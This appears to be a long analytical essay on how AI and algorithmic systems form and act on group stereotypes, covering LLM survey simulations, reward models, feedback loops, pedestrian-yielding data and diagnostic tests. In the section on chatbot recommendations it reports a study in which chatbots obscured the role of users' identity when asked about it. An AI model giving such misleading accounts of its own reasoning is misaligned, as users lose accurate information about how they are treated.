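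The models' answers were also less varied than people's. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five positions on a scale. A plausible cause is the later training to make the models helpful and inoffensive, which Wang and colleagues suspect contributed in the GPT models. They also attribute the lack of variety partly to cross-entropy, the standard measure of error in training, which they say rewards a model for producing the most likely text. That explanation seems doubtful, because if 70 percent of people would say yes, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 70 percent, so a model that minimised it perfectly would reproduce the variety.

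### How general is the problem?

Some tests find smaller errors. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a test with preregistered predictions. The simulated respondents agreed with one another too much, but they correctly anticipated which questions would divide groups, and in which direction, for three of the four group comparisons. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports a model that hardly used identity. Replacing a simulated person's entire demographic description changed the model's answers by less than 2 percent of their error. Differences in prompt wording and model probably explain some of this disagreement.

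Different models may also stereotype the same people differently. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.1's simulated partisans fitted a stereotype of hostility toward the other party, while Gemini's fitted one of favoritism toward their own. Errors can also be larger for one group than another. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) compared three models' predictions with people's answers about vaccine safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was off by an average of 1.62 response categories for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. The other two models were also less accurate for Republicans, though the gaps were smaller.

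A narrow spread isn't always a fault, because the best forecast for an individual leaves out whatever the forecaster can't know, and so should vary less than people do. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), one model's predictions typically had 0.49 times the standard deviation of people's real answers. That ratio would be exactly right if the model's information explained 0.49², or 24 percent, of the variance in those answers. This reasoning doesn't apply to Bang and colleagues' results, because their models were supposed to produce a realistic population, which would vary as much as real people do.

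Making the models answer more randomly replaces stereotyping with inconsistency. Real people mostly give the same answers when surveyed again ten days later. When Bang and colleagues added variety to Qwen through randomness, backstories or instructions to avoid stereotypes, its simulated people were only 33 to 59 percent as consistent as real ones. Giving each simulated person a few stable views that depart from their party's line worked better, though the result was still less realistic than a second sample of real people.

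### From simulated people to a decision

Chen and colleagues went further than most and calculated which group a product or marketing team would target if it relied on the simulated answers. The models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large, and the team would have chosen the wrong group in half of the American cases and most of the international ones.

Exaggeration alone can't explain the wrong choices. If 30 percent of one group and 20 percent of another want a product, a forecast of 50 and 10 percent still identifies the right group. The models must often have ranked the groups in the wrong order. Exaggeration matters more when a team is deciding whether groups need different products. On the international survey, the models predicted differences that don't exist among real people in up to 41 percent of cases.

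The team's rule doesn't favor any group, so the forecasts cause the unequal treatment. But the researchers calculated the decisions themselves, and no real customers were affected.

### Guessing what the user wants

A recommender system based on collaborative filtering usually has a history of ratings. A chatbot may have only a sentence or two from the user, so it has more reason to rely on whatever they reveal about their identity.

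Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, tested several popular chatbots with users from four American racial groups. The chatbots made racially stereotypical recommendations both when users stated their identity and when they only hinted at it. When users asked about the influence of their identity, the chatbots' replies obscured it.

Someone who mentions their background while asking for a recommendation may want the chatbot to use it, but someone whose wording only hints at their background hasn't asked for that. The experiment measured only the recommendations, not the predictions behind them, so it doesn't clearly show whether the chatbot's forecast or its objective changed. The chatbot might have predicted that the user would like a stereotypical choice, or its training might have rewarded such recommendations regardless of what the user wanted.

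### The price of a bicycle

The third use affects people who never talk to the model. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about a named person, such as how much to offer for that person's bicycle. They used 42 prompts and 40 names that Americans strongly associate with Black or white men or women, and ran each combination 100 times. Some prompts gave no details, some added a description, and some added both a description and a relevant number, such as the bicycle's estimated value. The table shows some of GPT-4's average answers.

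| Question | No details | Description | Description and number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer for a bicycle (white seller / Black seller) | $154 / $74 | $342 / $338 | $394 / $394 |
| Offer for a house (white seller / Black seller) | $348,488 / $351,640 | $302,528 / $275,710 | $449,675 / $449,412 |
| Chance of winning at chess (man / woman) | 50% / 50% | 85% / 79% | 76% / 76% |
| Chance of winning a city council seat (white candidate / Black candidate) | 43% / 43% | 43% / 43% | 52% / 45% |

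With no details about the bicycle, the average offer was $226 for a seller with a white man's name and $61 for a seller with a Black woman's name. The model had to infer everything else from the name, including what kind of bicycle it was.

Adding a description nearly removed the racial gap for bicycles but created one for houses. Some of GPT-4's replies about houses included the explicit assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighborhood.

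The numbers worked well when they almost determined the answer. In the chess prompt, the named player has a rating of 1800 and the opponent 1600, and the standard formula for chess ratings gives the stronger player a 76 percent chance. GPT-4 gave that figure for everyone. In Aigner and Cain's terms, the evidence about the individual was so reliable that the group deserved almost no weight. The council prompt gave the amount of money a candidate had raised, which is a much weaker predictor of who will win, and a racial gap appeared only after the researchers added that amount.

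The chess and election questions ask for probabilities, so the answers show changed forecasts directly. The offers are harder to interpret. Suppose a buyer values a bicycle at $500 and can offer $400, which the seller will certainly accept, or $300, which the seller may refuse. Offering $400 gains the buyer $100. Offering $300 gains $200 if the seller accepts, so it is better on average when the chance of acceptance is above 50 percent. A model that put this chance at 40 percent for one seller and 60 percent for another would advise offering the first $400 and the second $300, even if its only goal was to save the buyer money. But GPT-4 gave only the offers, so we can't tell whether it forecast the sellers' responses differently, assumed one bicycle was worse, or repeated an association between names and prices.

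An experiment with a trust game isolates the forecast better, because the models only predicted what people would do and did not choose an action themselves. *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game* (2024) asked three small models to predict how much money one named person would entrust to another. The predictions varied with the race and gender that the names suggested.

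### Do newer models still react to names?

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The applications differed only in the applicant's name. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant. In hiring, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants on a five-point scale, a tiny difference that could be due to chance. Being listed first had an effect comparable to or larger than that of any demographic group.

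This is encouraging, but names are only one kind of cue. Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) and found that the size and even the direction of a bias can depend on which cue signals the group. Models can also often recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran used applications that were identical except for names and asked the models what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. The two researchers therefore relied on less obvious comparisons for their ranking results.

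Other recent results are mixed. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests the actions of AI agents, found significant differences in four of 34 comparisons. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six locally run models fill blanks in sentences with one of two names. The models tended to choose names that were older, more popular, white and less stereotypically male. The task didn't involve forecasting or deciding anything about a particular person, so it's unclear how much this tendency would affect advice.

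The results of any one audit can also go out of date quickly. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers decide how much to invest in startups with identical pitches but founders with different names and universities. Graduates of elite universities received more money in all 16 model tests over 13 months. But one model's premium for these graduates was about a fifth smaller a year later, although the model's name hadn't changed, and the replacements for retired models gave premiums of different sizes. The audit again measured decisions, which might reflect a prediction, right or wrong, that elite graduates' companies will do better.

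None of these 2026 studies repeats the bicycle and chess questions or the chatbot recommendations. The new hiring results are good evidence about hiring, but a model that treats job applicants equally could still assume that some sellers will accept a lower price.

### Stereotypes in the reward

A language model can also learn stereotypes from what its training rewards. Developers commonly collect people's choices between pairs of replies, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model to produce replies that get high scores. The reward model usually turns its scores, r₁ and r₂, into a probability that people prefer the first reply:

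probability = e^r₁ ÷ (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If the first reply scores 0.5 points higher, the probability that a rater prefers it is about 62 percent. The reward model is itself a forecast model, since it predicts what raters will choose, but it also serves as the objective for training the language model. If it gives stereotyped replies higher scores, training encourages the language model to produce them even when it has learned enough to give more accurate ones.

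*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) examined seven reward models. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim both flee an explosion, and the reward model scores possible answers about who planted the bomb. Without further information, the right answer is "unknown". Two of the seven tended to prefer stereotyped answers to such questions, while two others tended to prefer "unknown". Telling the reward models whose views to represent barely changed their scores, and most models matched a group's opinions better without the instruction.

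Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested a larger set of models, including 16 dedicated reward models. Each model chose between a stereotyped sentence and one that reversed the stereotype. Twelve of the 16 significantly preferred the gender stereotypes, and none preferred the reverse. On race, seven preferred the stereotypes and seven preferred the reverse. An overall average can hide differences between gender and race. Skywork-8B, for example, looked almost neutral overall but chose the stereotyped sentence about 64 percent of the time for gender and 43 percent for race.

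These preferences could affect what users see. Suppose a chatbot drafts two replies, each with an independent 50 percent chance of being stereotyped, and shows the one the reward model scores higher. There is a 25 percent chance that both drafts are stereotyped and a 50 percent chance that only one is. If the reward model picks the stereotyped draft in two-thirds of those mixed pairs, users will see a stereotyped reply 58 percent of the time. Neither study tested this on a real chatbot or trained a language model with the scores.

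Better forecasts wouldn't remove a bias in the objective, as with the robot that learned a penalty for passing near hooded tops. But a biased objective can also produce biased forecasts. A language model rewarded during training for blaming the Muslim man would learn to make that prediction, and the fault would then look like a bad forecast.

### Forecasting groups on purpose

Some researchers want forecasts to differ by group. People who plan bus routes or model epidemics need to know how students, workers and retirees move around a city, but most movement records don't include age or gender. *Learning Demographic-Conditioned Mobility Trajectories with Aggregate Supervision* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, a method that doesn't need demographic labels for individuals.

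ATLAS first learns to generate realistic trips from unlabelled records. It then adjusts the trips for each group until the simulated totals for each region match the real ones, using

region's average = sum over all groups of (group's share of the region × group's average)

Suppose older people make up 80 percent of one district and 30 percent of another, and that residents average 2.6 park visits a month in the first and 1.6 in the second. If each group has the same average in both districts, older people must average 3 visits and younger people 1, because 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 and 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6.

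The method needs districts with different mixes of people. In this example, an error of 0.1 visits in the difference between the districts becomes an error of 0.1/(0.8 − 0.3), or 0.2, in the difference between the groups. If older people made up 52 and 50 percent of the districts, the same error would become 5 visits. The estimate could also reflect a feature of a place rather than a trait of a group, for example if the first district had better parks. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the model other information, such as where people live and work.

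ATLAS was tested on real trips by people whose ages and genders were known. Compared with a model that ignored demographics, it reduced the mismatch between simulated and real trips within each group by 12 to 69 percent, depending on the aspect of travel. Jensen-Shannon divergence, the measure of mismatch, compares whole distributions, so a model that gave every retiree the same typical day would score badly.

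A city could reasonably use such forecasts to decide how many buses a district needs, which doesn't require predicting where any particular retiree will go.

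## Can a stereotyped forecast make itself come true?

A forecast is self-confirming when it leads to actions that make people behave as predicted. This can happen because the records that forecast models learn from often depend on how a system treated the people recorded. For example, people will walk through a doorway if they see a robot stop, but will probably stand aside if it keeps coming. If the system acts on a stereotype and then learns from people's reactions, the records can end up supporting the stereotype.

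### The doorway a month later

In one version of the doorway example, 8 percent of each group step out if the robot goes first, but the forecasts are 6 percent for Anna's group and 14 percent for Ben's. The robot therefore goes before Anna's group and waits for Ben's. Suppose 90 percent of people walk through when it waits.

After a month, the logs show that 8 percent of Anna's group and 90 percent of Ben's stepped into the doorway. If engineers retrain the model on these logs but leave out what the robot was doing, the forecast for Anna's group will move from 6 percent to the correct 8, while the forecast for Ben's will rise from 14 percent to 90. The error for Anna's group disappears because the robot kept testing that forecast by going first, but it never went first with Ben's group, so the error in their forecast grows.

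Adding the robot's own action to the model's inputs would prevent the jump to 90 percent, but it wouldn't correct the 14 percent figure. The logs would contain no cases of the robot going before someone in Ben's group unless the robot sometimes did so on purpose.

Ben's group hasn't really changed in this example, since its members would still behave like Anna's if the robot treated them the same way. But people can adapt to the treatment they expect, and then the groups become different.

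### How employers can make equal groups unequal

In Arrow's theory of discrimination, employers' beliefs about group differences could already help create those differences. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, worked out a version for promotions. Workers first decide whether to pay for training that would qualify them for a better job. Employers can't see who has trained, but they see each worker's group and test result. In the simplest case, the result is a pass, a fail or unclear. Only trained workers pass and only untrained workers fail.

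Suppose training costs each worker between $0 and $10,000, with costs spread evenly across that range in both groups, and a promotion is worth $7,500 to anyone who gets it. The result is unclear for 60 percent of trained workers and 20 percent of untrained ones. An employer gains $1,000 by promoting a trained worker and loses $3,000 by promoting an untrained one, so promoting someone with an unclear result pays only if they are at least 75 percent likely to have trained.

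Now suppose employers believe that 60 percent of group W and 30 percent of group B have trained. By Bayes' rule, a member of W with an unclear result has trained with probability

(0.6 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 82 percent

and gets the promotion. For a member of B, the probability is

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 56 percent

and the employer says no.

Workers who expect this treatment will train at different rates in the two groups. In group W, a trained worker is sure of promotion and an untrained one has a 20 percent chance, so training adds 80 percentage points, worth $6,000. Training costs less than that for 60 percent of the group, so 60 percent train. In group B, only a clear pass leads to promotion, which gives a trained worker a 40 percent chance and an untrained one no chance. Training is therefore worth only $3,000, and 30 percent train. Employers' beliefs about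 both groups are then exactly right, even though the groups started out identical.

The employers lose from this too. They make an average of $360 per worker from W and $120 from B, and would make $360 per worker from each group if they expected as much of B as of W. But no employer can fix the problem alone. Workers don't know which employer they will meet, so if one firm promoted B workers more generously, it wouldn't persuade more of them to train, and it would lose money on the promotions.

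Forcing employers to promote both groups at the same rate may not fix it either. In this example, if fewer than one worker in twelve belongs to B, the cheapest way to comply is to promote everyone in B whose result is unclear and a third of those who fail. Failing then matters less, so training is worth only $4,000 to workers in B, and 40 percent of them train. That is an improvement, but employers would promote people with unclear results voluntarily only if they believed that at least 50 percent had trained, so they would go back to their old policy once the rule ended. Coate and Loury also show that equal promotion works under other conditions, and that it can make employers' beliefs about B even worse.

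An audit that compared the employers' forecasts with the workers' actual training would find no error. The employers would be wrong only if they thought the difference had existed before they acted on their forecasts. The model proves that such a loop is possible, but it doesn't show that any real gap between groups arose this way.

### Woodcutters who learn to sell stone

In *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations*, Gelpí, Tang and colleagues (2024) simulated an economy in which a loop of this kind developed. The agents were small neural networks that learned by trial and error to earn points. Some succeeded in 75 percent of their attempts to chop wood but 25 percent of their attempts to mine stone. Others had the opposite skills, and a third type was good at building houses.

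An agent earned a point by selling two units of wood or stone to a market agent. The sale went through only if the market agent correctly predicted whether the seller was bringing wood or stone. The market agent gained a point for a sale and lost one for a wrong prediction, whoever the seller was. It saw nothing of the seller except a 16-digit code.

In the first experiment, the codes had nothing to do with skill, so the market agent had to learn about each seller separately. This took longer with more sellers, but with 300 of them, the agent's predictions matched their skills 95 percent of the time, and the sellers mostly gathered and sold what they were good at.

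In the second experiment, three of the 16 digits in each seller's code marked the seller's group. Half of each group shared one specialty and the rest split equally between the other two, so a group known for wood had two woodcutters for every miner. The other digits still identified each seller, so the market agent could have learned individual skills as before. But it learned the group pattern first and began to expect wood from nearly everyone in the woodcutters' group.

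Miners in that group then had to choose between wood, which they gather slowly, and stone, which is worthless if the market agent won't accept it. A miner needs an average of 2.7 attempts to gather two units of stone and 8 to gather two units of wood, so stone is normally the better choice. But if a refused sale only wastes a turn, wood becomes the better choice once the market agent expects stone less than about 15 percent of the time. The share of gathering in which agents with a minority skill used that skill was about 21 percentage points lower than in the first experiment, and their share of skilled sales was 11 points lower. Each miner who switched gave the market agent another reason to expect wood.

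Stereotyping was much stronger in large populations. With 30 agents, the market agent still usually predicted minority agents' behavior from their own skills, but with 600 it based its predictions almost entirely on their group. Agents with the majority skill earned more than similar agents had in the first experiment, and those with a minority skill earned less. Total earnings hardly changed, so someone monitoring only the total would have had little reason to investigate.

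In the third experiment, Gelpí and colleagues replaced the sellers a fifth at a time with untrained ones whose skills were unrelated to their group. The stereotype still got stronger, because the market agent already expected a particular product from the new sellers. Once all the sellers were new, the researchers replaced the market agent as well. The new one learned the same stereotype from sellers who had adapted to the old one, even though the groups no longer differed in skill. Total earnings had also fallen by then.

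### The same game with people

Gelpí and colleagues then had 447 people play one side or the other, against behavior recorded from the third experiment. About half played sellers with a minority skill. Their odds of offering the product they were good at gathering, when the market expected the other one, were less than a tenth of the odds for participants whose market expected the product they were good at gathering. The difference grew as they played.

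The other participants played the market and guessed what aliens of different colors would bring. Their odds of guessing an alien's specialty correctly were about seven times as high if most of its group shared that specialty. Relying on the group may have been reasonable, because each person made 150 guesses about a population of 300 aliens and so had little chance to learn about individuals. Aigner and Cain's formula would give the group a lot of weight in that situation.

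Participants also filled in questionnaires about whether they thought existing social arrangements were fair and whether they favored hierarchy between groups. Their answers were almost unrelated to how much they stereotyped. People who cared more about social justice distinguished less between majority and minority aliens, but only because they made more mistakes about the majority. Gelpí and colleagues conclude that these stereotypes can persist without biased motives.

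That seems right for this game, and the results from the artificial agents support it, since those agents had no goal except points. But participants had no history with purple aliens, so we can't learn much from the questionnaires about how far prejudice sustains stereotypes about real groups. The recorded opponents also couldn't respond to the participants. The experiment shows that people conform to a stereotyped forecast and that people form one from conforming behavior, but it tests these two effects separately.

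An older experiment by Skrypnek and Snyder, which Gelpí and colleagues describe, used live partners. Male students divided tasks with a female student they couldn't see, and gave her more stereotypically masculine tasks if they thought she was a man. When the women next chose tasks for themselves, those whose partners had thought they were men chose more masculine ones.

The simulation is the closest available demonstration of how a stereotyped forecast can sustain itself. It measured the forecasts, how the agents changed in response, and what a new forecast model learned from the changed behavior. The market agent's rewards included no term for group membership. But the simulation's design made this loop likely. Sellers earned nothing from a sale unless the market agent predicted them correctly, so they had a direct reason to be predictable. Pedestrians and film viewers seldom have such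 a strong reason to do what a system predicts. The groups also differed on average at first, so the experiment shows that a stereotype can persist after the difference that started it is gone, but not that one can form without an initial difference.

### When recommendations become ratings

A recommender system has a simpler loop. It suggests films, users watch some of them, and the system treats what they watched as evidence of their taste. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated 20 rounds of this loop, starting with a million real MovieLens ratings, 75 percent of them from men.

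In each round, an algorithm recommended films to everyone and simulated users accepted some of them. The probability of accepting a film was

probability = e^(α × rank)

where α is a negative number. If α were −0.1, a user would accept the first film on the list 90 percent of the time and the tenth 37 percent. The simulation made up a rating for each accepted film, added it to the user's history and retrained the algorithm.

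Popular films gained the most. Say the system has D ratings and a round of recommendations adds K more. If the recommended films are more popular than the existing average by θ (theta), average popularity rises by K × θ ÷ (D + K). With 900 old ratings, 100 new ones and a θ of 10, it rises by 1. The rise is small, but the next round starts from the higher average.

Mansoury and colleagues tested a neighborhood model, a matrix factorization model and a list of the most popular films. With all three, the mix of genres in women's histories moved further from its starting point than the mix in men's. The women's mix also moved toward the original average for all users, most of whom were men. Bias disparity compares ratings with recommendations at a single point in time, so it wouldn't show this drift.

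The recorded tastes of men and women became more alike, whereas the woodcutters and miners had become more distinct groups. The system forecast that women would like what most users like, and after enough rounds its records matched that forecast.

The simulation probably overstates the effect, because a simulated user's choice depends only on a film's position in the list. Someone who hates action films is as likely to accept one at the top as someone who loves them, whereas real users can ignore bad suggestions. Mansoury and colleagues also make clear that only the recorded tastes change, since the simulated users have no inner preferences. The simulation therefore can't show whether a real woman who kept getting action films would come to like them.

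### Could this happen on the road?

Human drivers may already yield less readily to Black pedestrians, a pattern that self-driving cars could learn. In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2014), three Black men and three white men in identical clothes took turns waiting at a marked crosswalk in Portland, Oregon. Over 88 crossings, an average of 2.02 cars passed the Black men before one stopped, compared with 0.98 for the white men. The Black men waited an average of 9.8 seconds and the white men 7.4.

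The first car stopped for 49 percent of the Black men's crossings and 56 percent of the white men's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap therefore came from later cars, and Goddard and colleagues suggest that drivers may copy the car in front. Each group had only three men, so differences in how individual men stood or looked at drivers could also explain some of the gap.

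Later studies mostly agree, but the size of the effect varies. NITC, a US transportation research center, reports that in a follow-up experiment the first car was more likely to stop for white pedestrians, and that drivers more often stopped beyond the stop line when the pedestrian was Black. At unmarked crosswalks, drivers rarely stopped for anyone. *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017) describes an experiment in which one Black woman and one white woman crossed roads in Las Vegas. At a crosswalk in a high-income neighborhood, more cars drove through while the Black woman was in the road than while the white woman was. In Milwaukee, drivers were only 2 percent more likely to yield to white pedestrians, according to Streetsblog's *Most Milwaukee Drivers Don't Yield to Pedestrians at Crosswalks* (2018).

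The largest of these studies, Haddad, Podnar and colleagues' *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, analysed video of 17,251 crossings at two intersections in Austin, Texas, instead of using actors. Drivers failed to yield in 16.9 percent of encounters with Black pedestrians and 12.5 percent of those with white ones. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, including whether the pedestrian was breaking the rules, drivers were about 22 percent more likely to fail to yield to Black and Brown pedestrians, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

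Data like these could well be used to train a forecast model. In *Using Infrastructure to Boost Safety in a PNT World*, Haddad and Bhat (2025) offer the labelled Austin crossings for training and testing systems that detect pedestrians and predict what they will do. In a poster about the same research, Beliveau, Haddad and colleagues warn that AI systems trained on biased data could encode the existing disparities. They did not train a model to test this.

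The table separates the measured parts of the possible loop from the guesses.

| Link in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Drivers yield less to Black pedestrians | Measured in several US cities, with effects of very different sizes |
| Black pedestrians wait longer as a result | Measured by Goddard and colleagues with six men at one crosswalk |
| Training data show these longer waits | Conjecture; Haddad and colleagues recorded yielding and rule-breaking but did not report waiting times |
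| A forecast model learns to expect Black pedestrians to wait | Conjecture |
| A car using the model goes first more often | Conjecture |
| Pedestrians wait for the car, and the new recordings strengthen the forecast | Conjecture |

The fourth link depends on the model's inputs. Many forecast models use only a person's position and past movement, which may contain little information about race. Camera images contain much more. A model that uses them could also correctly learn that people wait when cars don't stop, if its training data include how each car was moving.

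Even if a model did learn to treat Black pedestrians differently, it might not expect them to wait. In Austin, they crossed against the rules in 11.5 percent of cases, compared with 8.2 percent for white pedestrians. Goddard and colleagues suggest that drivers who refuse to stop may push people into crossing unsafely, so the way drivers treat Black pedestrians could partly explain this difference. A model trained on such data might predict that Black pedestrians will step out, and a car using it would brake for them earlier. People are more likely to step out in front of a car that is slowing down, so this forecast could also confirm itself, though it would delay the car's passengers instead of the pedestrian.

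## How can the fault be found and repaired?

When a system treats two groups differently, the cause may be its forecasts, its objective or a real difference between the groups. Each cause needs a different repair, and repairing the wrong part can hide the problem or create a new one.

### What actions alone can't show

Bohren and colleagues show why watching decisions is not enough. In their model, an employer combines a test score with a belief about the group's average, much as in Aigner and Cain's formula, and hires anyone whose estimated productivity reaches a certain bar. The lowest score that gets someone hired is

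lowest score = (1 + τ/η) × bar − (τ/η) × believed group average

Here τ (tau) is how tightly the employer thinks productivity clusters within the group, and η (eta) is how precise the employer thinks the test is. In one of the paper's examples, τ/η is 0.25, the bar for group M is 6, and the employer believes that M averages 5, so members of M need a score of 1.25 × 6 − 0.25 × 5 = 6.25.

Members of group F need 6.75. Perhaps the employer believes that F also averages 5 but dislikes the group and sets a bar of 6.4 for it. Or perhaps the bar is 6 for everyone and the employer believes that F averages only 3. Both explanations give 6.75. Knowing F's true average doesn't help much. If it is 4.5, a researcher who assumes the employer knows this will calculate a bar of 6.3 for F and report prejudice, even if the employer is only misinformed.

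One solution is to ask employers what they believe, as Bohren and colleagues did in their experiment. Another is to give them more evidence about each applicant. With ten test results instead of one, τ/η falls to 0.025, and members of M need an average score of 6.025. The prejudiced employer then requires 6.435 from F and the misinformed one 6.075, so the gap between the groups falls from 0.5 to 0.41 for the prejudiced employer and to 0.05 for the misinformed one. This second method doesn't show whether the employer is wrong about the average, the spread or the test's precision. The added evidence must also be of the same kind, because the employer might trust a school record more for one group than for another.

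A tester could similarly let a robot watch people for longer before they reach the doorway. If the difference in treatment fades, the forecasts are the more likely cause. This wouldn't work on a robot whose forecast model uses only the last half second of movement.

### Testing the parts separately

Engineers can also record each forecast, overwrite it and run the planner again, which nobody can do with a human employer's predictions. They should start by giving the system people's true positions, to rule out a fault in perception.

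Next, the engineers can change only the group cue. An actor or a simulated pedestrian repeats the same walk with a different apparent age, and they compare the forecasts and the actions. If the forecast stays the same but the action changes, the group must be affecting the planner or the objective some other way.

They can also replace the forecast, preferably with the rate at which people who look alike to the robot step out when it goes first. This closes the gap in the stereotyped case, where everyone at the doorway had a true chance of 0.08 of stepping out but the robot waited for all of Ben's group and none of Anna's. It leaves the gap unchanged in the version with mixed groups, where 0.14 and 0.06 were the best available forecasts. Using what each person went on to do instead can be misleading. It would also close the gap in the stereotyped case, because the robot would wait for 8 percent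 of each group. But in the mixed case it would shrink the gap from 100 percentage points to 8, although the forecasts contained no stereotype.

Finally, engineers can give the planner identical forecasts for Ben and Carol. If they gradually raise the probability for both, a neutral planner will start waiting for each of them at 0.1. If the planner starts waiting at 0.08 for Ben and 0.15 for Carol, its objective gives more weight to Ben's safety.

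| Test | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the group cue | Forecast and action both change | The group affects the forecast, which may be changing the action |
| Change only the group cue | Only the action changes | The group affects the planner or the objective |
| Replace forecasts with measured rates | The gap closes | The forecasts were wrong |
| Replace forecasts with measured rates | The gap remains | A real difference, limited information or the objective |
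| Enter the same forecast for everyone | The gap remains | The planner or the objective treats the groups differently |

Varying the objective while keeping the original forecasts shows how much the gap depends on the penalties. With forecasts of 0.06 and 0.14 and a collision penalty of 10, the robot treats the two groups differently only if the penalty for waiting is between 0.6 and 1.4 points. At 0.5 it would wait for everyone, and at 1.5 it would go before everyone. An engineer could therefore remove the gap by changing the waiting penalty, but it might return at another doorway where the penalties were different.

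If the forecasts turn out to differ by group, the next job is to find out why. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, split the difference into three parts:

difference in forecasts = difference in true rates + difference in measurement error + difference in estimation error

Suppose that 9 percent of Ben's group and 7 percent of Anna's really step out, a gap of 2 points. The robot's sensors record some people in Ben's group as stepping out when they only lean forward, so the logs show 12 and 7 percent, a gap of 5 points. The model then forecasts 14 and 6 percent, which widens the gap to 8 points. Better sensors and better training could remove 6 of those points. The other 2 would remain unless something changed how the groups behave.

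Existing automated tools for tracing faults look for failures such as collisions. The tool in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lines up the outputs of all the car's modules in time, then tests hypotheses about which module best explains the failure. The first module to behave oddly isn't always the cause. *MoDitector* (2025) searches for situations in which a single module causes a failure. It found 75.3 such situations for prediction, 71.7 for planning, 55.3 for perception and 14.3 for control (presumably averages over several runs). These counts depend on how the tool searches, so they don't show how often each module fails on real roads. Both tools might miss a car that merely waits longer for one group.

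### Where the tests fail

A system that turns camera images directly into steering has no separate forecast that testers can replace or hold fixed. They can only change the group cue or let the system observe the person for longer.

Replacing the forecast can also fail in a system that has one, because some planners use forecasts poorly, as Distelzweig and colleagues found. One of the planners they tested uses a single network to predict everyone's movements, including the car's own. Overwriting part of that network's output gives the rest of the system inputs unlike any it was trained on. So if replacing the forecast doesn't change the gap between groups, the original forecast may still have been at fault.

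Even "what really happened" is hard to define in a simulator. In Distelzweig and colleagues' reactive tests, other cars responded to the simulated car, but pedestrians repeated their recorded paths whatever the car did. Tran and colleagues gave their simulated car perfect perception, which they acknowledge can't represent the complexity of real situations. A gap between groups that starts with the cameras would not appear in such a test.

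### Should forecasts ignore the group?

The simplest repair is to delete the group label, which can make forecasts more accurate as well as fairer. *When Less Is More* (Csaszar, Jue-Rajasingh and Jensen, 2023) models a decision-maker who predicts performance from a characteristic, such as gender, that correlates with performance without causing it. Although the extra information should help in theory, people use it inconsistently, depending on their mood or how they read an ambiguous case, according to Rice Business' *Discrimination Isn’t Just Unethical*.

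Suppose two groups of equal size average 51 and 49 points on some measure of performance. Ignoring group membership adds an error of 1 point to a manager's predictions, for a squared error of 1. A second manager adjusts for the group. The adjustment is right on average but varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 2 points, which adds a squared error of 4 instead. If the groups averaged 55 and 45, ignoring the group would add a squared error of 25, so even the second manager should adjust. Csaszar and colleagues conclude that using group membership improves predictions only under very specific conditions.

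In laboratory experiments, Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2022), in *Discrimination Without Reason*, likewise found that people gained less accuracy from group information than a rational model would predict. Participants trusted their own judgments of individuals too much and applied crude biases about groups. Esponda and colleagues argue that helping people use information better could reduce discrimination considerably without reducing accuracy.

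Rice Business acknowledges that AI could remove the inconsistency that moods cause, but a model's estimates for a group are similarly unreliable when it learns from few examples. The PIE dataset, for instance, contains about 17 children. If children's walking speeds have a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, an average estimated from 17 of them will typically be off by 0.3/√17, or about 0.07 m/s. Unless children's true average speed differs from everyone else's by more than that, the model would do better to ignore age.

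Ignoring the group can be dangerous, which is the strongest argument against doing it. Suppose nine in ten pedestrians average 1.4 m/s and the rest, who are older, average 1.0 m/s. Before anyone moves, a model that ignores age forecasts 1.36 m/s for everybody and so predicts that they will cross a 7-meter road in 5.1 seconds. A typical older person would still have almost two meters to go by then.

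Deleting the group label also leaves its proxies in the data. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017) says that leaving out race is inadequate when predicting reoffending, because the remaining inputs are highly correlated with race. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that deleting the label changes nothing if a model can reconstruct the group perfectly from other features. Designers could also delete the correlated features, which *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls suppression, but this could remove useful evidence such as walking speed.

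Sometimes the same evidence means different things for different groups. In an example from *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), managers' ratings help predict men's performance beyond what their past sales show. If the managers rate women carelessly or unfairly, a model that knows each employee's gender can learn to rely on women's sales instead. Training a separate model for each group goes further, and *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) shows that it can improve accuracy for both a majority and a minority. The paper also warns that someone could use the method to discriminate by choosing a bad rule for combining the models.

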